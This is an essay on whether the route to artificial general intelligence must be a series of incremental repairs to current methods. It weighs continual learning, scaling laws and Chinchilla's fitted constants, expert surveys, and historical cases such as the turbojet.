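# Must progress toward general artificial intelligence be incremental, built on the failures of existing methods?

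## What the disagreement is about

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that could learn and do nearly all the intellectual tasks people can. Several of the largest AI companies aim to build one within about a decade. Researchers disagree about whether today's methods will lead to AGI and, if they won't, how much of those methods must be abandoned.

Suppose a firm uses a language model to do its accounts. On Monday the model takes two hours to work out that one supplier writes the day first in its dates and another writes the month first. On Tuesday a new session begins, and unless someone saved a note, the model has to work this out again, because nothing inside it has changed since its developer finished training it. A human bookkeeper would have remembered. One researcher thinks the existing design can be fixed by giving the model a notebook to read at the start of each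 session, or by training it overnight on the week's lessons. Another takes the failure as proof that the design is wrong, since the model learns in one phase and works in another, and thinks the notebook only hides this.

The missing ability is called continual learning, which means learning from experience after deployment without losing earlier knowledge. The UK government's AI Security Institute interviewed experts about what current systems lack, and its report *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* records that some of them thought AGI was impossible without continual learning.

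### How current methods work

Today's leading systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might come after AGI, describes the standard way to build them.

Developers begin with pretraining. They collect a very large body of human writing, cut it into short pieces (tokens), and train a network to predict each token from the ones before it. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. A probability of 0.25 gives a penalty of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the average penalty. The network learns grammar and geography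 to the extent that they help it predict the next token, without anyone programming them in. Almost every large model uses the transformer architecture, whose central operation, attention, relates each token to all the earlier ones.

A freshly pretrained network continues text, which may not answer the question it was given. Developers therefore tune it on examples of instructions with good answers, and on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts a task many times and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best where a program can do the scoring, as with code that must pass tests. These later stages used to take less computation than pretraining, but Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year they have begun to match and overtake it.

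Then the developer freezes the parameters and releases the model. The bookkeeping model has trouble because its parameters are frozen. After release, any further gain has to come while the model is being used. A model can write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many candidate answers and search among them. It can also retrieve documents or call tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter.

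### What counts as a repair

A method fails when it lacks a property or does not perform a task that people want from it. Some failures have been observed, while others are predicted. AISI notes that when Anthropic put its Claude model in charge of a vending machine, the business did not make a profit. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models will never make adequate agents because they cannot foresee the consequences of their actions. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that LeCun sees the absence of domestic robots as a symptom of this limitation.

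Observing either sort of failure is not enough to identify its cause. For example, language models sometimes state falsehoods with great confidence. AISI suggests that the model may be poor at estimating what it knows, or that its training may have rewarded confident claims. If the reward is the cause, a developer can fix the problem by changing only the scoring, but if the network has no usable estimate of what it knows, the repair probably requires more fundamental changes. Much of the disagreement over incremental progress is about the causes of failures like this one.

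An incremental change keeps most of a method's parts and alters those that people blame for a stated failure. A paradigm shift replaces the core, such as the architecture, the training objective or the way the system learns. This distinction is hard to apply in practice.

Genewein and colleagues distinguish "evolutions" of the current paradigm from true shifts. Evolutions are topics on which a large and active research community already works with frontier-scale models. Shifts are more dramatic changes, such as completely novel architectures or optimisation procedures, and are much harder to predict. But the number of people working on an idea doesn't determine how much of the existing machinery it keeps, so some of the classifications are strange. Genewein and colleagues include frozen parameters in their description of the current paradigm, yet they count continual learning, which may involve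 unfreezing them, as an evolution. They also count Mamba as an evolution, though it seems to be a novel architecture. It does not use attention, so the computation needed to process a text grows in proportion to the text's length rather than to the square of its length. World models, which are internal representations of how an environment behaves, appear in both categories.

People use "continual learning" for both incremental changes and paradigm shifts, so a prediction that AGI needs continual learning leaves open whether it needs a new paradigm. Giving the bookkeeping model a notebook to read each morning is an incremental change, because the network and its training stay the same. If the network instead rewrites its own parameters all day as it works, it learns in a different way, which is a paradigm shift by the definition above.

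Even a paradigm shift can be a response to earlier failures. Genewein and colleagues expect such shifts to come in response to hitting the ceiling of the current paradigm. Whether new methods respond to failures is therefore a separate question from whether they are modest.

A theory of intelligence, as opposed to a new method, explains what general intelligence is and how it works in a way that lets someone derive a design from it. That last requirement is hard to meet. Genewein and colleagues say that "Universal AI", the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence, is well understood. Its best-known form is an ideal agent that considers every computable world it might be in, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can carry out that calculation. The theory describes perfect general intelligence fairly exactly, but an engineer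 would still have nearly all of the work to do.

### Three meanings of "incremental"

People use "incremental" to describe changes in methods, changes in what systems can do, and the pace of progress over time. Progress can easily be incremental in one of these senses but not in another.

Suppose an agent has a job of 100 steps, gets each step right 99% of the time, and never corrects a mistake. It finishes the job without error about 37% of the time (0.99^100). If a check after each step catches and corrects nine errors in ten, each step is right 99.9% of the time, and the agent finishes about 90% of its jobs without error. The job length at which it has an even chance of success rises from about 69 steps to about 690. This is a very modest change of method, but a customer would see a system that mostly failed and now mostly works. Real errors are not this independent, though AISI also makes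 the point that small errors compound over long tasks. A real example of such a change is extra computation at the time of use, which Genewein and colleagues credit with expanding what models can do, to some degree, without making them larger.

Conversely, replacing attention with something like Mamba changes the core of the network, and the most direct benefit is that long texts take less computation to process.

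The size of a jump in ability depends on how people score it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted under human direction, cites research by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues on abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. The improvement looks sudden when researchers score answers as right or wrong, but smooth when they score the probability that the model gives to the right answer.

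A forecast that AGI will come by small steps does not imply that it will come late. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on it grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Each trend has been fairly steady, but multiplied together they give roughly a factor of ten a year, or ten billion over a decade if the trends lasted. The safety researcher Paul Christiano defines even a "slow" takeoff of AI as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, which would be far faster than anything in economic history.

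### The three positions

The first view is that researchers will reach AGI through a series of new methods, each fixing failures of the one before it while keeping most of it. This is close to what Christiano calls "prosaic AGI", general AI built without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is close to this view. Kahn quotes him as saying that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs", and the gaps Hassabis lists include continual learning, long-term memory, and learning from a few examples. Such a breakthrough could be a repair or a shift, depending on what it replaces.

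The scaling view is that current methods mostly need more computation and data. Its proponents rely on scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and computation. Sarma and colleagues name Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as an example. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that models would reach "Nobel-level" research in multiple fields within two years. On this view, algorithms may also improve, but those improvements are incidental compared with the added computation.

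Others hold that no series of repairs to existing methods will produce AGI, because nobody yet has the theory of intelligence that engineers would need to know what to build. LeCun only partly fits this group. He says the field needs a completely different approach, but he is not waiting for a theory. He already has in mind a system that learns from video to predict events at the level of objects and concepts.

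The labels other people use make the first view hard to find. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues distinguish "scaling maximalists" from "paradigm shift advocates". The second group includes both people who think deep learning has hit a fundamental limit and people who expect only targeted improvements to architectures, with AGI in the 2030s or 2040s. Under these labels, a researcher who wants better memory and attention that needs less compute is a paradigm shift advocate, but Google DeepMind would call the same researcher a believer in evolution.

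### How opinion is spread

The most cited figure comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, for its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). In the survey, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Of the 475 people surveyed, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. The 76% is probably a share of only those who picked AGI, because AAAI let people choose their themes. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied systems.

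More importantly, AAAI's question was about scaling. Someone who thinks one good fix to memory would be enough should answer "unlikely", and so should someone who thinks neural networks are entirely the wrong approach. The figure counts against the scaling view, at least among academics in early 2025, but it does not help decide between the other two.

Press coverage soon lost this distinction, though Fortune (2025) kept the wording about scaling up current approaches. A New York Times passage that appears in Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon* said that respondents doubted "the methods used to build today's technology", which is a much broader claim. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* narrowed the question to large language models and put "dead end" in the headline, even though an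 approach that needs additions can still be built on.

Another AAAI question is a little more relevant. Of those who answered, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would need at least half of its techniques to come from symbolic AI, the older tradition of explicit rules and logic. That would take much more than scaling. But the figure doesn't distinguish between a language model that calls a logic program as a tool, which keeps the model at the core, and a system with logic at its centre, which replaces it.

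Later surveys have mostly asked about dates. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute polled its standing panel of experts, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. To count as AGI, a system must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. Forecasts depend heavily on the definition. Sarma and colleagues point to a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. It is also hard to tell from a date how a respondent expects AGI to arrive. Someone who answers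 2050 may expect two decades of steady repairs, or a missing theory that turns up in 2045.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, surveyed 350 experts and interpreted their polarised answers as a split over methods. It supposed that one camp expects scaling laws to hold and that the other expects breakthroughs to make frontier models smaller and cheaper. Those breakthroughs would change the price of AI, but CFR's interpretation does not address whether the methods behind it can reach AGI.

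## The case that new methods grow out of the failures of old ones

The view that researchers will reach AGI through a series of repairs rests on an argument with four premises:

1. People look for a new method when an existing one fails at something they want.
2. They can tell from the failure what to change, and they keep whatever worked.
3. So each new method differs only a little from the one before it.
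4. Researchers will reach AGI by steps like these.

The notebook for the forgetful bookkeeping model fits the first three premises well. But the argument shows that progress *must* go this way only if the premises hold for every important invention between now and AGI.

### Why small repairs are so common

Firms always want to cut costs, but that doesn't determine which machine an engineer works on first. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, argued that the state of the technology often does. When one part of a system improves, another part begins to hold it back, and the people who run the system can hardly avoid noticing. Rosenberg called anything that directs attention in this way a "focusing device".

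One of his examples is a steel alloy for cutting tools that Frederick Taylor and his associates exhibited in Paris in 1900. It cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, when the previous maximum for heavy cuts had been about 20. Existing lathes could not take the strain. Over the next decade, lathe makers built heavier beds and stronger feed mechanisms and replaced the cone pulleys with gears that an operator could change by moving a lever. Each change had an obvious reason, and together they produced a very different machine.

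The philosopher Karl Popper described the growth of knowledge as a cycle in which people start from a problem, try a tentative solution, look for its errors, and end up with a new problem. In his political writing he advised reformers to change a little at a time, because after a sweeping reform nobody can tell which part caused which result. An engineer who changes one component and reruns the test does so for the same reason.

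Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that most scientists spend most of their time on what he called normal science. They accept a paradigm, meaning a shared body of theory, methods and model solutions, and solve puzzles within it. When they can't solve a puzzle, they suspect their equipment or their own skill long before they suspect the paradigm. This is sensible, since the paradigm still solves many other problems and nobody has a replacement ready.

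In *The structure of invention*, the economist Brian Arthur (2007) looked at the inventions that seem least like repairs, including radar and the turbojet. He argues that every technology has a base principle, the idea of using some effect for a purpose. A clock, for instance, works by counting the beats of something that oscillates at a steady rate. He considers an invention radical if it serves an old purpose through a new base principle. By that test, James Watt's steam engine, though economically important, was only an improvement on Thomas Newcomen's, because Watt added a separate condenser but kept the same principle.

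Even radical inventions, Arthur found, often begin with a need that existing methods don't meet, and inventors always assemble them from things that already exist. Most of the work is then solving the problems that the new principle creates, so a chain of failures and repairs can also occur inside a single radical invention. Gary Starkweather's idea for the laser printer was to draw a page on a copier drum with a laser. The laser was too heavy to move back and forth thousands of times a second, so he kept it still and swept the beam across the drum with a rotating many-sided mirror. The sides of the mirror then had to line up to within six seconds of arc (1/600 of a degree), and machining them so precisely would have cost far too much, so he designed a lens to correct the error.

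### The argument applied to AI

In 2016, Christiano claimed only that prosaic AGI was possible, and he put the chance that people would build it at more than 10%. He saw no convincing argument against it. He also thought the previous thirty years had shown that learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation do surprisingly well compared with approaches that require understanding how to think. He estimated that someone in 1990 who had to write down a concrete way AGI might work could already have given a probability of 10–20% to the same group of possibilities.

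This is a claim about what people could build, although Christiano made it to argue about priorities in safety research. It is also weaker than the four premises. A completely new architecture could replace the core of current methods without teaching anyone anything fundamental about intelligence, and the result would be prosaic but not incremental. AGI that came from scaling alone would be prosaic too.

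Genewein and colleagues accept the first premise but not the third. They report a relatively broad consensus that the current paradigm is insufficient for human-level AGI. They think some "evolutions" of this paradigm will be necessary, but that researchers may also pursue paradigm shifts more intensely once scaling stops producing gains.

Hassabis has given the best-known version of this argument. At Davos in January 2026, he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy* that it remained to be seen whether scaling up existing ideas would be enough. If pushed, he would bet on needing one or two more big innovations. He was sure that large foundation models, the general-purpose networks produced by pretraining, would be a key component of the final system. His only question was whether the system would need other components too.

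This does not clearly make Hassabis an incrementalist. Asked about continual learning, he said that showing the model a user's data was not enough, and that ideally the technique would be one that "actually changes the model over time". He suggested combining foundation models with the methods of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself board games by playing against itself. Unfreezing the foundation model's parameters would be a paradigm shift, but the proposal keeps the model itself and in most other respects repairs the existing approach.

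Hassabis is more of an incrementalist about what follows a breakthrough. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) introduced, he recalled DeepMind's early attempt to play the video game Pong from the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen. For months the program could not win a single point, and he wondered whether the company was ten or twenty years too early. Then it won a point, and after that it started winning games. He said that once something works, there is usually a way to improve it, and he called this the history of AI. But this rule doesn't cover getting something to work in the first place, which was the uncertain part of his own example.

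The gaps Hassabis names have changed since January. On 3 December 2026, by then Google DeepMind's chairman, he spoke at MIT about consistency and originality. 虎嗅网's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the event, reports his view that models still make mistakes on basic problems and cannot come up with an original hypothesis on the level of Riemann's. His standard for AGI is unusually high: a system that could have invented general relativity. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that he has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it. Even so, he shortened his forecast during the year from 5–10 years to 2–3.

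### The turbojet and the first premise

In 1928 Frank Whittle, a cadet at the Royal Air Force college at Cranwell, wrote a thesis on the future of aircraft design. According to HistoryNet, he reasoned that aircraft would have to fly high to go much faster, because air resistance is lower there. But piston engines and propellers lose efficiency with height, so both speed and altitude would be limited unless someone found a different kind of engine.

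A piston engine needs oxygen to burn its fuel, and at ten kilometres a cubic metre of air contains only about a third as much as at sea level. A supercharger, which forces extra air into the engine, helps up to a point. The propeller has a separate problem at high speed, because its tips move forward with the aircraft as they rotate. Their speed through the air is √(v² + r²), where v is the aircraft's speed and r is the tips' rotational speed. For a propeller three metres across that turns 25 times a second, r is about 236 metres per second. If the aircraft flies at 100 metres per second (about 220 miles an hour), the tips move at about 256, well below the speed of sound. If it flies at 200, they move at about 309, which is faster than sound at ten kilometres (about 300). Shock waves then form at the tips and waste much of the engine's power.

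The historian Edward Constant, in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), used the turbojet to define the term "presumptive anomaly". A presumptive anomaly occurs when science implies that an existing technology will fail under some future conditions, or that a radically different one would do much better, before anyone has seen the existing technology fail. The aerodynamic theory of the 1920s implied that well-streamlined aircraft could approach the speed of sound, but that propellers could not drive them that fast.

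Propeller aircraft were nowhere near that limit in 1928. Meher-Homji reports in *The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery* that the power of piston aircraft engines rose from under 350 horsepower in 1925 to over 3,500 in 1945 through gradual refinement alone. The first jet aircraft, the German Heinkel He 178, flew during that period, on 27 August 1939, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Converging Paths of Whittle and von Ohain* (2006).

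A jet would also have been a worse engine than a propeller at the speeds of the 1920s, so anyone who judged the two by the flying people did then would have kept the propeller. The share of a jet's power that goes into moving the aircraft is, ideally, 2v/(v + w), where v is the speed of the aircraft and w is the speed of the exhaust relative to it. With an exhaust speed of 1,200 miles an hour, that share is 29% at a flying speed of 200 miles an hour and 59% at 500. A propeller can do far better than 29% at 200 miles an hour because it pushes back a large mass of air quite slowly.

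A defender of the first premise can answer that a predicted failure is still a failure. Whittle wanted high speed at high altitude, the piston engine could not deliver it, and that was why he looked for something else. I think—

that is a fair answer, but it has a cost for the AI versions of the argument. If theory can reveal a failure in advance, nobody has to wait for current methods to hit a ceiling before replacing them. Genewein and colleagues mention one possibility of this kind themselves, since they think a paradigm shift might overcome complexity-theoretic limits of current architectures, and those are limits that researchers derive on paper.

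Other inventions began without a failure of either sort. Arthur describes a second route, in which someone notices a new phenomenon and then thinks of a use for it. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays by accident in 1895, and within two months he was circulating a picture of the bones in his wife's hand. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing. The defender can say that doctors already wanted to see inside the body and to cure infections, and that unmet needs decide which discoveries people develop. Arthur partly agrees, since he lists the lack of a pressing need among the reasons a phenomenon may go unused for years. But the need then explains only why people took up the discovery, not where the new method came from.

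Rosenberg describes a case that is even harder to explain as a response to failure. A crank would have turned the back-and-forth motion of Watt's steam engine into rotation, but Watt invented a different gear, largely because he feared that someone else's patent covered the crank. Saying that the crank "failed" because it was legally risky would stretch the word so far that every invention would answer a failure, since every invention offers something that people want and did not have. Rosenberg made the same objection to explaining inventions by the wish to cut costs, which is always present and so cannot explain why a particular invention came when it did.

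### Finding the part to blame

The second premise requires that people can tell from a failure what to change. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with other assumptions, so a wrong prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions is false.

Nineteenth-century astronomers met this problem twice. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. Observers found Neptune in 1846, close to where he said it would be. Mercury's orbit also differed from the prediction, by about 43 seconds of arc a century, and Le Verrier again proposed an unknown planet, but there wasn't one. Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory of gravity. Nobody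 could have told from the orbits alone which of the two failures required a new theory.

Whittle had the same difficulty with aircraft. Both the piston engine and the propeller worked poorly in thin air, and he considered using the piston engine to drive a fan inside a duct. Arthur quotes him as saying that he later thought of replacing the piston engine with a turbine, and then found it odd that he had taken so long. Hans von Ohain, the other inventor of the jet, may have started from a different complaint. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers (IMechE) writes that he wanted an engine that ran smoothly, whereas Whittle wanted to outperform the piston engine and propeller. Arthur, however, describes both men as aware of the old system's limits.

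The defender can fairly reply that AI software is easy to take apart. Researchers can remove one component from a model, retrain it and measure the difference, a procedure called ablation, and they can repeat this many times before an aircraft firm could build one engine. Many failures are also as obvious as Rosenberg's example of a good amplifier connected to a bad loudspeaker. If a model cannot recall last week's work and has nowhere to store it, adding a memory is a fairly clear first thing to try.

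But ablation cannot measure the contribution of a part that nobody has invented. The inconsistency that Hassabis complains of, like confident falsehoods, could have a shallow cause or a deep one. Developers will sensibly try the easy repairs first. If those work, the second premise looks true, but if they only partly work, developers still won't know whether to try another repair or start again.

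### Why a failure need not lead to a small change

Even if every new method is developed to fix a failure in an old one, and people always find the faulty part, the third premise doesn't follow, because the faulty part may be the core of the old method.

Kuhn's account of normal science supports the case for incremental progress, but he also explains most clearly how failures can lead to revolutions. In his account, scientific revolutions begin with anomalies, results that the paradigm did not lead anyone to expect. Scientists set most anomalies aside or eventually explain them. When important ones resist explanation for long enough, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and begin to consider rivals. An anomaly can therefore lead to puzzle-solving or to a revolution. Popper's view of science doesn't support the claim that progress must be incremental either. He recommended small steps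 in politics, but in science he admired bold conjectures and thought that cautious ones taught people little.

Rosenberg writes that the size of a technological discovery need have no systematic relationship to the size of the stimulus that prompted it. When engineers built a railway bridge over the Menai Straits in the 1840s, for example, the British Admiralty restricted its shape so that ships could pass. In response, they developed an entirely new technique for building bridges, and builders of cranes, ships and tall buildings also used what the engineers had learned about the strength of iron.

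A failure may also produce two very different responses for a social reason. People who know a method well can usually see another way to improve it, and they have a lot to lose if someone replaces it. Meher-Homji observes that no major engine manufacturer started the turbojet in Britain or Germany. *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how Herbert Wagner, at the German aircraft firm Junkers, thought the engine division too conservative and set up his own engine works. The same limit that led Whittle and Wagner to the jet led the established firms to build better piston engines, which remained a good business for some years.

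The defender can still cite Arthur's finding that inventors build even radical technologies from existing pieces. Compressors and turbines were in use before Whittle combined them, and the He 178 still had wings, a tail and a fuel tank. The jet changed one important part of the aircraft but replaced the core of the engine, so whether it counts as incremental depends on which of the two is considered the method.

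This ambiguity also affects AI. Replacing the network inside an agent changes little of the agent's software but all of the network. Arthur's test gives a different answer again in some cases. A language model that used Mamba instead of attention would still learn by predicting the next token, so he would presumably call it an improvement rather than a radical invention, despite its new architecture.

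However, the defender cannot establish the third premise by choosing whichever description makes the change look smallest. By that standard, the turbojet was incremental, and so is LeCun's proposed replacement for language models, which would still be a neural network that learns from data. Almost everyone in the debate would then agree that progress will be incremental, while disagreeing as much as before about what to build.

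### From "must" to "usually"

The fourth premise does not follow from the first three. Small steps may lead to AGI, or they may lead to very good systems that no further repair can turn into AGI. The second outcome is the main worry of those who think a theory has to come first. Evolution gives the defender some support, since natural selection produced human intelligence through mostly small changes, so at least one chain of small steps ends in general intelligence. But this doesn't show that such a chain starts from a transformer trained on text.

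So the argument does not prove that progress must be incremental, but most of it holds if "must" is changed to "usually". People usually look for new methods because they are dissatisfied with old ones, if we count failures they predict as well as those they have seen. They usually try the smallest repair that might work, for the good reasons Popper and Kuhn gave, and keep most of what they have. Rosenberg warned that historical examples prove nothing by themselves, but his examples and Arthur's make it reasonable to expect the next new method in AI to develop in the same way.

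The whole route to AGI is much less likely to be incremental than any single step along it. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten of the necessary inventions are incremental and that each is independent of the others. If two are still missing, as Hassabis suspects, the chance that both are incremental is 81%. If ten are missing, the chance that all are incremental falls to 35%. Even 81% is probably too high, because the missing inventions are not a random sample. Developers have strong reasons to make the easy repairs first, so the remaining problems will tend to be the ones that easy repairs did not solve.

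## The case that current methods need only more scale

The scaling view puts the number of missing inventions at zero, or close to it.

### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton, is the classic text for this view. Sutton argued that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but the gains level off, and simpler methods that can use far more computation overtake these programs. In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton argued that because computation keeps getting cheaper, a method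 designed for a fixed amount of it soon goes out of date.

This is a good argument against repairing a method by writing in the missing knowledge by hand, but a weaker one for sticking with current methods. The winners in Sutton's examples used different methods from the losers, not larger versions of the losers' programs. In speech recognition, deep learning later replaced the statistical models that had won in the 1970s.

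Sutton himself does not think language models are the route to AGI, and would rather build agents that learn from their own experience. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel paraphrased Sutton's objection, which is that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and specially built practice tasks to learn to use a spreadsheet. Sutton had already written in the 2019 essay that he wanted agents that can discover as people do, rather than agents that contain what people have discovered. A model trained on human writing contains many of those discoveries.

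### Amodei's version

In the same interview, Amodei told Patel that he still holds a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, called "The Big Blob of Compute". He lists seven things that matter: the amount of computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two techniques that keep the training numerically stable. In his view, cleverness beyond these "doesn't matter very much". He gave a 90% chance of what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre within ten years, and about even odds of it within one to three years.

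Later in 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that over a decade of evidence supported scaling laws and that another year or two of scaling would probably be enough. By November he was calling for developers to slow down, ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). What he wants companies to do has changed, but this is consistent with a forecast that scaling will keep working.

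### What a scaling law predicts

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, Amodei among them, showed that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as its size, data and computation grow. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average penalty per token on text the model has not seen, the same quantity that pretraining lowers. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is a floor that no model can get below, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra error from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra error from having too little data. A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers find all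 five constants by fitting the formula to real training runs, and no theory gives their values.

Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from one of the paper's charts and found that these values fitted it badly. Their fit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

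DeepMind used the 2022 results to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training data. Here is what each set of constants predicts for Chinchilla and for a model with ten times as much of both:

| | Hoffmann: Chinchilla | Hoffmann: ten times | Besiroglu: Chinchilla | Besiroglu: ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor (E) | 1.6900 | 1.6900 | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
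| Error from limited size | 0.0835 | 0.0382 | 0.0815 | 0.0366 |
| Error from limited data | 0.1632 | 0.0856 | 0.0752 | 0.0324 |
| Total (L) | 1.9367 | 1.8138 | 1.9739 | 1.8862 |

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the larger model needs a hundred times the computation. Its error is about 6% lower with the original constants and about 4% lower with the corrected ones. With the corrected constants, the typical probability that the model gives to the right token (e^−L) rises from 13.9% to 15.2%, and no model could get above 16.2%.

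The correction matters a lot for long-range forecasts. With the original constants, the larger model's predicted error is 1.8138, which is lower than any model can reach under the corrected formula. Chinchilla was already larger than any model used in the fit. Genewein and colleagues write that scaling laws have been highly predictive over a limited range, but that simple ones sometimes break down.

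The formula also covers only the slow fall in error on text that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, not what a model can do. Amodei's essay describes scaling laws as predicting an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities, but it takes a further argument to get from lower error to that increase.

### How the view absorbs failures

Repairing a method requires working out which part caused the failure. Proponents of scaling can mostly skip this step, because they usually attribute failures to too few parameters, too little data of the right kind, or too little training.

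Amodei told Patel that OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow body of literary text, and that getting better at that text did not make the model much better at other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could roughly continue the pattern, though nobody had taught it to. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as developers move from maths contests to many kinds of task. He also said that scores on OSWorld, a test of using a computer through its screen, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in 15 months.

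Language models have also done things that researchers predicted they could not. In January 2022 LeCun said that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By early 2023 OpenAI's models could answer questions about such situations.

This record is a good reason not to treat today's failures as permanent. It is weaker evidence that scale fixes them, because a new model usually differs from the last one in several ways at once. Between LeCun's prediction and its failure, for example, OpenAI had also begun to tune its models on people's judgments of their answers. People are also more likely to remember the failures that disappeared than the ones that remained, and models have continued to state falsehoods confidently through several generations. And since a developer can always add more computation, anyone can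 blame any failure on too little scale. To test that explanation, someone has to say in advance how much more computation would be enough.

The forgetful bookkeeping model from earlier is a harder case, because a larger network with frozen parameters still forgets. Amodei answered that the model can read what it needs each time. A million tokens of context is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute, and he thinks developers can extend it through engineering alone. Patel was not persuaded, because his video editors spend six months learning his tastes and users report that models get worse when given very long texts. Amodei replied that this may happen when a developer trains a model on shorter texts than it later has to handle. He thought there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, but that most of the economic value would come without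 it.

### Does lower error mean more general ability?

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared public language models by how well they could compress text, which is mathematically equivalent to predicting it, and found that average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line with compression. This finding is the main reply to the objection that a model could get better at predicting text by learning more names and turns of phrase, without getting better at reasoning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further and argues that the field's other methods are mostly ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

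But models with the same prediction error can differ greatly in ability. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that reinforcement learning does not affect pretraining error, because it happens after pretraining. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have an error of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of ability. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet have almost the same error but score 130, 133 and 140.

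Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining error barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, so almost all of the company's progress in that time came from the later stages of training and from reasoning models. But Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Raschka (2026) takes the data as support for the claim in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

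I would be careful with that seven-fold figure.

OpenAI measured the error on a small held-out dataset from its own codebase, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the measurement produced the curve's shape. Even if the drop is real, it shows that pretraining improved, which could be due to better data or algorithms rather than greater scale. It is also hard to forecast abilities from the error. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of error.

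### The supply of human text

The formula requires D to keep growing, but the supply of human-written text is limited. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would probably use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Starting from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, a developer could increase the data tenfold twice, to 140 trillion, but a third tenfold increase would exceed the stock.

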